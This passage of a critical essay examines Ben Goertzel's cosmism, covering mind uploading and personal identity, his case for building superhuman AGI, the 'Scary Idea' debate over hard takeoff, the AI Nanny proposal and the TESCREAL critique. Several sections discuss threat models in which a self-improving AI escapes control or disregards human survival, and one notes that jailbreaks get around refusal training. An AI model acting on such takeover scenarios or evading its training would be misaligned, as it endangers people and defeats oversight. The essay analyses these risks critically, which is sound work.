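Even a perfect upload would leave the third step in doubt, because "the same mind" can mean the same pattern or the same individual thing. Two copies of a novel are the same novel, but they are still two books, and burning one destroys a book. Between 4:14 and 4:15, Bob keeps nearly all his patterns, and he is also one continuous process in one brain. The comparison can't show which of these makes him the same person, because they always occur together in ordinary life, and uploading would separate them.

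Replacing the brain one neuron at a time is the most favourable case for uploading. The patterns continue throughout, and Bob talks and thinks as usual while a computer gradually takes over. Goertzel says that this would seem to settle worries about continuity. But even spreading the replacement of 86 billion neurons over ten years would mean replacing about 270 every second. If Bob survives that, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive the same operation in ten seconds, or all at once. If speed does matter, keeping the patterns isn't enough for him to survive, and if it doesn't, the gradual procedure is unnecessary. Current brain mapping is also very different from gradual replacement, since researchers have to preserve and slice a dead brain.

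Goertzel also considers building a "weak" upload of Bob from his writings and from videos of him. He guesses that this could capture the essence of a person, but he calls it an inferior form of uploading because the new mind might not feel like a continuation of Bob's thoughts. A more serious problem is that the writings and videos leave out most of Bob's patterns, so a weak upload fails by patternism's own standard. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the inner causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

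The claim that an upload is the same person as the original is hardest to defend when there are several uploads at once. Goertzel welcomes this possibility. He imagines one stream of awareness dividing into several, each in a different body or machine, and asks, "And why not?" An article in Mind Matters (2025) responds with an objection that also applies to Prisco's copies. It gives the example of three people who each have a claim to be a man called Smith. It argues that they can't all be him and that picking the one who woke up first would be arbitrary, then asks why Smith would bother with uploading if none of them is him.

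Derek Parfit gave the best-known reply to that last question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He agreed that a person who divides in two can't be identical to both of the resulting people, but he denied that identity is what matters. He thought what matters is that someone in the future has one's memories, intentions and character, and has them because of one's present mind. If Bob would be content with one upload that continued his mind in this way, a second upload in the next room doesn't make the first a worse continuation, so it would be odd to count the result as a failure because there are two.

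Parfit's reply is the best defence that a patternist has, but a patternist who uses it can no longer promise Bob that he will live on. They can only tell him that someone else will continue his mind, and that he should care about this as much as he cared about living. Suppose the scan leaves Bob unharmed, the upload wakes up, and a technician explains that the old Bob must now die. Most people in his place would object, however well the upload was doing. Parfit thought such people were mistaken about what matters, and he may have been right. But Goertzel presents uploading as a way to make the self immortal, and his readers are likely to expect more than Parfit's view can support.

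### New bodies, instant skills and slow change

Goertzel raises some of the strongest objections to uploading himself. He writes that people think with their hearts, lungs and guts as well as their brains, and that a human brain in a different sort of body would fairly quickly reorganise itself into something that was barely the same mind. An upload in a desktop computer would have no body at all. Goertzel suggests giving uploads a body that shares the main features of a human one but doesn't decay so fast. That would help, but in suggesting it he concedes that copying the brain's patterns isn't enough. By Goertzel's own account, Bob might survive being moved into an ordinary computer but cease to exist soon afterwards.

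He also imagines a technology that instantly changes a mind into what it would have been after ten years of studying advanced mathematics. He says this seems "more like killing yourself" and putting a more knowledgeable being in your place. Yet he believes that someone who spent ten years studying would survive. The mind at the end could be the same in both cases, pattern for pattern, so survival must depend on how the change happens.

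These claims don't flatly contradict the argument for uploading. An upload moves the patterns without changing them, while the instant mathematician's patterns change a lot at once. Goertzel could say that a mind survives as long as its patterns never change too much too quickly, and his definition of continuity of self comes close to this. A mind must change smoothly, and at each stage its self must feel that it is preserving itself. If it changes too fast, one mind dies and another is born in the same vehicle.

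Goertzel doesn't specify how fast is too fast, and the feeling of continuity is a poor guide. Engineers could build a weak upload that felt certain it was Bob, even though it had made up half its memories of his childhood. Goertzel also requires actual continuity, and his account has to rely mainly on that requirement.

Goertzel asks what would become of him if he lived for a billion years and changed by 1% a year. If each year replaces 1% of whatever is there, the share of the original left after *n* years is 0.99ⁿ. About half remains after 69 years, 37% after 100 years and 0.004% after 1,000 years. This calculation assumes that every part is equally likely to change. If the same few habits kept changing while others stayed the same, some of the original could last much longer.

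Goertzel answers that gradual change provides enough continuity. Each year's self shares 99% of its patterns with the previous year's, and nobody loses themselves overnight. Similarly, a woman of eighty has little in common with the child she was at four, but people still call them the same person. However, she usually remembers something of her childhood, while the thousand-year-old might remember nothing of their first century. Tsiolkovsky's atoms, which begin each new life without memory, offered a similar kind of immortality. Goertzel's version is better, because at every stage there is someone who remembers last year and wants to see the next. But it still gives a person living now little more reason to care about that thousand-year-old than about a distant descendant.

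Some people might therefore prefer to change slowly and stay recognisable, while others might give up continuity to become something greater sooner. Goertzel leaves this choice to each mind, and he treats death the same way. He calls research into longer life one of the most important things anyone can help with, but he thinks forcing immortality on people is nearly as bad as forcing death on them. Fedorov wanted everyone resurrected and made no exception for people who didn't want to be. The dead can't say whether they want to come back, so anyone who shared both men's hopes would have to resurrect people before asking them, then let them die again if they chose to.

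## The case for building superhuman AI, and its critics

Besides uploading existing people into new bodies or machines, Goertzel wants to create minds that were never human. His goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can transfer knowledge between domains, have new ideas and make sense of unfamiliar situations at least as well as people can. He expects such a system to keep improving itself until people can no longer understand its thinking.

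Goertzel's case in the Manifesto has four premises. People can build superhuman AGI and almost certainly will this century. Such minds would have more joy and growth than people, so creating them is good in itself. Rivals, including armies, will develop dangerous technology anyway, so it may be safest to develop beneficial AI quickly. And growth always carries risk, so risk alone is no reason to stop. He concludes, "Design it with proper values in mind, then bring it on".

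### The forecast of 2010

Goertzel admitted that the AI programs of 2010 were very far from human-level general intelligence. He still expected superhuman AGI within a few decades, "conceivably even the next decade". That decade passed without it, but the longer forecast now looks good. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

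Goertzel was less successful in predicting how it would happen. He listed several possible routes, including imitating the brain and learning from patterns in texts. He favored combining several learning algorithms in one system, which would control virtual characters and robots and learn from teachers as a child does. In an October 2010 blog post, *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, he estimated that 33 people could build an "AGI toddler" in about five years for $25 million. He had money for only a handful of people, so his design was never fully tested. In 2025 his team was still working on a system called Hyperon. The most capable systems grew out of learning from text, though their developers also train them by trial and error and give them tools. Goertzel still maintained in 2025 that larger language models would not lead to AGI, which has become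 harder to believe since.

### Minds worth creating

Goertzel concedes that narrow AI, which does particular tasks without general intelligence, would probably do a fairly good job of helping with disease and poverty. He wants to go further because he thinks helping new minds come into existence has value in itself, just as helping other people does.

But helping someone is different from creating someone, because a drowning man is worse off if nobody helps him, while a mind that nobody builds doesn't exist to miss anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we have a moral duty to make people happy, but not to create more people who would be happy. Goertzel could answer that joy and growth are good wherever they occur, so a universe with more of them is better even if nobody would have missed them. That position is respectable, but it leaves open how much the joy of new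 minds should count against harm to people who already exist.

Goertzel's claim that superhuman minds would feel more joy is also hard to reconcile with his warning, in the same chapter, that it is "a profound danger" to think of nonhuman minds as if they were human. A mind that keeps forming richer patterns is growing by his definition, but neither that definition nor panpsychism establishes that it enjoys growing. Goertzel expects most people to turn themselves into such minds once they can. His case is stronger for them, because they would be choosing for themselves and could start with small changes.

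### Rivals and risk

Goertzel accepts that a peaceful world with a benevolent committee in charge of technology would almost surely handle AI differently. In the real world, many groups are working on powerful technologies without coordinating, and some want to dominate others by force. He therefore sees a strong, "though not unassailable", argument for moving quickly towards beneficial uses.

But every group can make this argument about itself. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer to go slowly, but each fears the other will rush. Both then rush in the name of safety and create the race they feared. Goertzel replies that humanity won't stop technological progress voluntarily, whatever he does with his own career. He may be right that one more project makes little difference. But his claim about humanity is a prediction about politics, and if a coordinated world would do better, that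 is a reason to work on coordination as well as on AGI.

The fact that growth always carries risk does little to justify building a superhuman AI, because the builder risks everyone's life, not only their own as a climber does. Some of those people would refuse if asked, so Goertzel's own value of choice counts against building it. Goertzel doesn't recommend rushing, however. In a chapter on "building a god", by which he means a superhumanly intelligent, powerful and benevolent entity, he writes that nobody thoroughly understands the risks and benefits. He thinks people need to study the question much more before they can know whether and when to build one. This fits with "bring it on" only if the builders get the values right first.

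### Whether humanity has to survive

Goertzel devotes a chapter to whether cosmism advocates human extinction and answers that it does not. He writes that abolishing humans by force would be "a rather strong violation of the value of choice". He hopes people will decide to become something more joyful, but he would let others stay as they are, as long as they don't reduce everyone else's joy, growth and choice.

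He then imagines a choice between a static, depressing, fascist world dominated by humans and a joyful, free and growing world without them, and prefers the second. More generally, if humanity's survival violently contradicted higher values, "then the values would win". Preferring one world to another doesn't entitle anyone to kill the people in the worse one, and Goertzel doesn't say it does. He also thinks such a conflict is extremely unlikely, because humans will be too weak compared with the minds they create to do much harm to joy and growth in the universe.

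Superhuman minds would have no need to remove humans in self-defence, but humans would be too weak to defend themselves. People clear forests because they want the land, even though the birds there pose no threat, and a superhuman mind might likewise find a use for the Earth that creates more joy. Humans would then have to rely on the value of choice for protection, and Goertzel doesn't treat that value as absolute.

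Someone once asked Goertzel whether he would stop working on AI if he knew it would directly harm a massive number of people. He answered that a path leading to massive destruction is probably not the best one, and that people can find a better one. This is his usual advice to "obsolete the dilemma", and it leaves open what he would do if nobody found a better path in time.

### Cosmists and Terrans

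The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, a friend of Goertzel's, expects a third world war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them so that humans remain the dominant species. The futurist Ray Kurzweil replied that the war would be short, because the side that favours advanced technology would have much better weapons. Goertzel sees some truth in this, but adds that opponents of technology might find allies in a high-tech splinter group.

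A government can oppose superhuman AI and still have nuclear weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known opponents of building it under present conditions, is enthusiastic about most other technology. The philosopher Émile Torres notes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay AGI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Kurzweil's retort doesn't apply to opponents like these.

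Goertzel hopes that de Garis is wrong but can't rule out violence. He expects the conflict between growth and preserving humanity to disappear eventually, though the way there "might not entirely be pretty". The Terrans would presumably want a guarantee that humans will be all right, but he writes that any permanent guarantee would be "bloody hard to come by". If so, their fear is reasonable. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* announces that the two friends will continue the argument on Future Day 2026, discussing whether such a war is inevitable and whether humans should accept becoming the "number two" species.

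### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's plan for an AGI toddler led to a public dispute with followers of the Singularity Institute for AI, Yudkowsky's research organisation. Goertzel had once been its Director of Research, though he directed only his own project there. Commenters told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone. He replied later that month in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

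He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. What he called the Scary Idea was the stronger claim that it is highly likely to do so unless its designers can prove in advance that it is safe. He had found no clear written argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
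- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it, an event known as a "hard takeoff".
- A hard takeoff would probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist, unless its designers had proved it safe.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible in 2010. He later made the good point that nobody will pick a mind at random, since people will start from some version of human values. His case against the fragility of human values was less convincing. He argued that they must be robust because they have changed so much over time, but they changed among creatures with similar bodies and needs, which an AGI wouldn't share. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He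 had no strong view of how likely a hard takeoff was to end badly.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof would require an exact definition of safety and a correct theory of physics. His closest attempt, a design called GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to build. He was probably right that safety is hard to prove, but that difficulty doesn't make AGI any safer.

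Goertzel's strongest argument was that people would also die if AGI were delayed, because it could cure diseases. He joked that anyone who avoided building it over speculative worries was killing his grandma. Suppose, generously, that AGI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that now occur each year, and that building it today carries a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 400 million lives, which is between six and seven years of deaths at the current rate. A shorter delay that removed the danger would save lives, even without counting future generations. Goertzel's critics can therefore argue for delay even if disaster is unlikely, but they must show that waiting would reduce the risk.

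### From the AI Nanny to decentralised AGI

Goertzel proposed in 2010 to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technology. In the Manifesto, he had already described the extreme view that humans are too unreliable to manage their own inventions and asked, "Do we need an AI babysitter?" In 2012 he published an article on whether a global AI nanny should delay the Singularity until people understand it better.

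An AI nanny could end the race by stopping every dangerous project at once. But it would have to be powerful enough to overrule governments, and people would have to trust it with that power. It is also supposed to allow time to learn how to give a superhuman AI good values, but its builders would need to know how to do that before they built it.

By 2025 Goertzel was arguing for nearly the opposite. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Goertzel replied in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that AGI would be safer if thousands or millions of people built and governed it, because it would be less likely to pursue the narrow goals of one company or army. He compared it to open-source software, which is often safer than closed software. He has also argued for speeding up decentralised development in a debate with Liron Shapira, published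 as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

This makes sense if many people govern one system together, but much less if each group runs its own. If a thousand groups each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Programmers can usually repair open-source software after someone finds a fault, but not if the fault has already caused human extinction. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about hard takeoffs. Publishing the code would make it easier for such people to do this.

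### How well training instils values

The critical review *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's core argument that as a mind becomes smarter, it gains new options, and early attempts to control it stop working. For example, evolution shaped people to have children, but people became clever enough to invent contraception.

Goertzel answers that intelligence and values tend to develop together. Mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans can sympathise with a wider range of creatures than most other mammals can. But mammals care for their young and many live in groups, which may explain their compassion better than intelligence does. He also points out that developers can influence language models' behaviour through training. This suggests that people can teach values to machines, but if training can push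 equally capable models towards different values, it also suggests that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it.

Training is also still unreliable. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training. A model that refuses a plain request but grants a disguised version hasn't firmly learned the value behind the refusal. Developers have not met Goertzel's condition for "bring it on" until they can rely on a model's values to hold in unfamiliar situations.

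Goertzel is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on this point than his reply suggests. He accuses them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but a reader pointed out under the article that the book's claim concerns AI built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel also thinks language models have the wrong architecture, and says he is building Hyperon differently partly so that it will be more capable of doing good on purpose. His optimism therefore applies more to the systems he would like to see than to the ones the leading companies are building.

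### The TESCREAL charge

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to the whole outlook behind these arguments. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Rationalists are a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to find ways of doing the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. Torres argues that this bundle is a central reason, along with profit, that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Torres and Gebru trace much of the motivation for building AGI to Anglo-American eugenics.

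Torres calls cosmism "transhumanism on steroids" and quotes passages from the Manifesto about merging with technology, uploading minds and re-engineering spacetime. These passages all come from the Ten Cosmist Convictions, which Prisco drafted, and they fairly represent what modern cosmists hope for. Jacobin (2025) repeats Torres's charge that many Silicon Valley leaders have "human extinctionist preferences" because they want digital beings to replace biological humans. The charge is only half true of Goertzel, who opposes forcing anyone to change but whose values could be satisfied without any humans.

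The rest of the evidence is about Goertzel himself. In its summary of the 2024 paper, Globaia notes that he popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", helped produce the first book on it and took part in the Extropian movement. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, had worked at his firm Webmind and went on to co-found DeepMind, a leading AI company. This is good evidence that Goertzel helped shape the field, but Legg worked for him about a decade before the Manifesto appeared, and their connection was a shared interest in AGI.

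Torres doesn't show that cosmism influenced the companies. Torres mentions Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel's role in starting OpenAI, but connects these men to the bundle mainly through transhumanism and longtermism. Goertzel's experience also counts against much influence. If cosmism had influenced Silicon Valley's investors, its leading advocate should have found it easier to raise $10 million for his AGI project. He wrote in October 2010 that he had spoken to a number of people rich enough to fund it, and that many were interested but not confident enough that it would succeed.

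In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that people on opposite sides of the AI debate share assumptions outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about much but both believe in elections. Sharing assumptions doesn't give them one ideology, and many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also calls cosmism "a near-synonym to extropianism". This description overlooks Goertzel's panpsychism, but it raises the question of what the C adds to TESCREAL.

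Torres makes this problem worse by defining a "TESCREAList" in two ways, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone linked to more than one part of it. On the looser definition, an effective altruist who is also a longtermist counts, even if they have never heard of cosmism. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh go further and compare the critique to a conspiracy theory in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which they discussed on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The comparison is unfair, since Torres and Gebru describe real and mostly public overlaps between these groups, but overlaps alone don't show why anyone set out to build AGI.

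Gebru and Torres also object to AGI for a reason that doesn't depend on who influenced whom. They argue in their paper's abstract that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but can't properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. This is a serious problem for Goertzel's plan to learn about AGI ethics from toddlers and butlers. A robot's good behavior in a kitchen is little evidence of how a far more intelligent successor would behave with the power to run a country.
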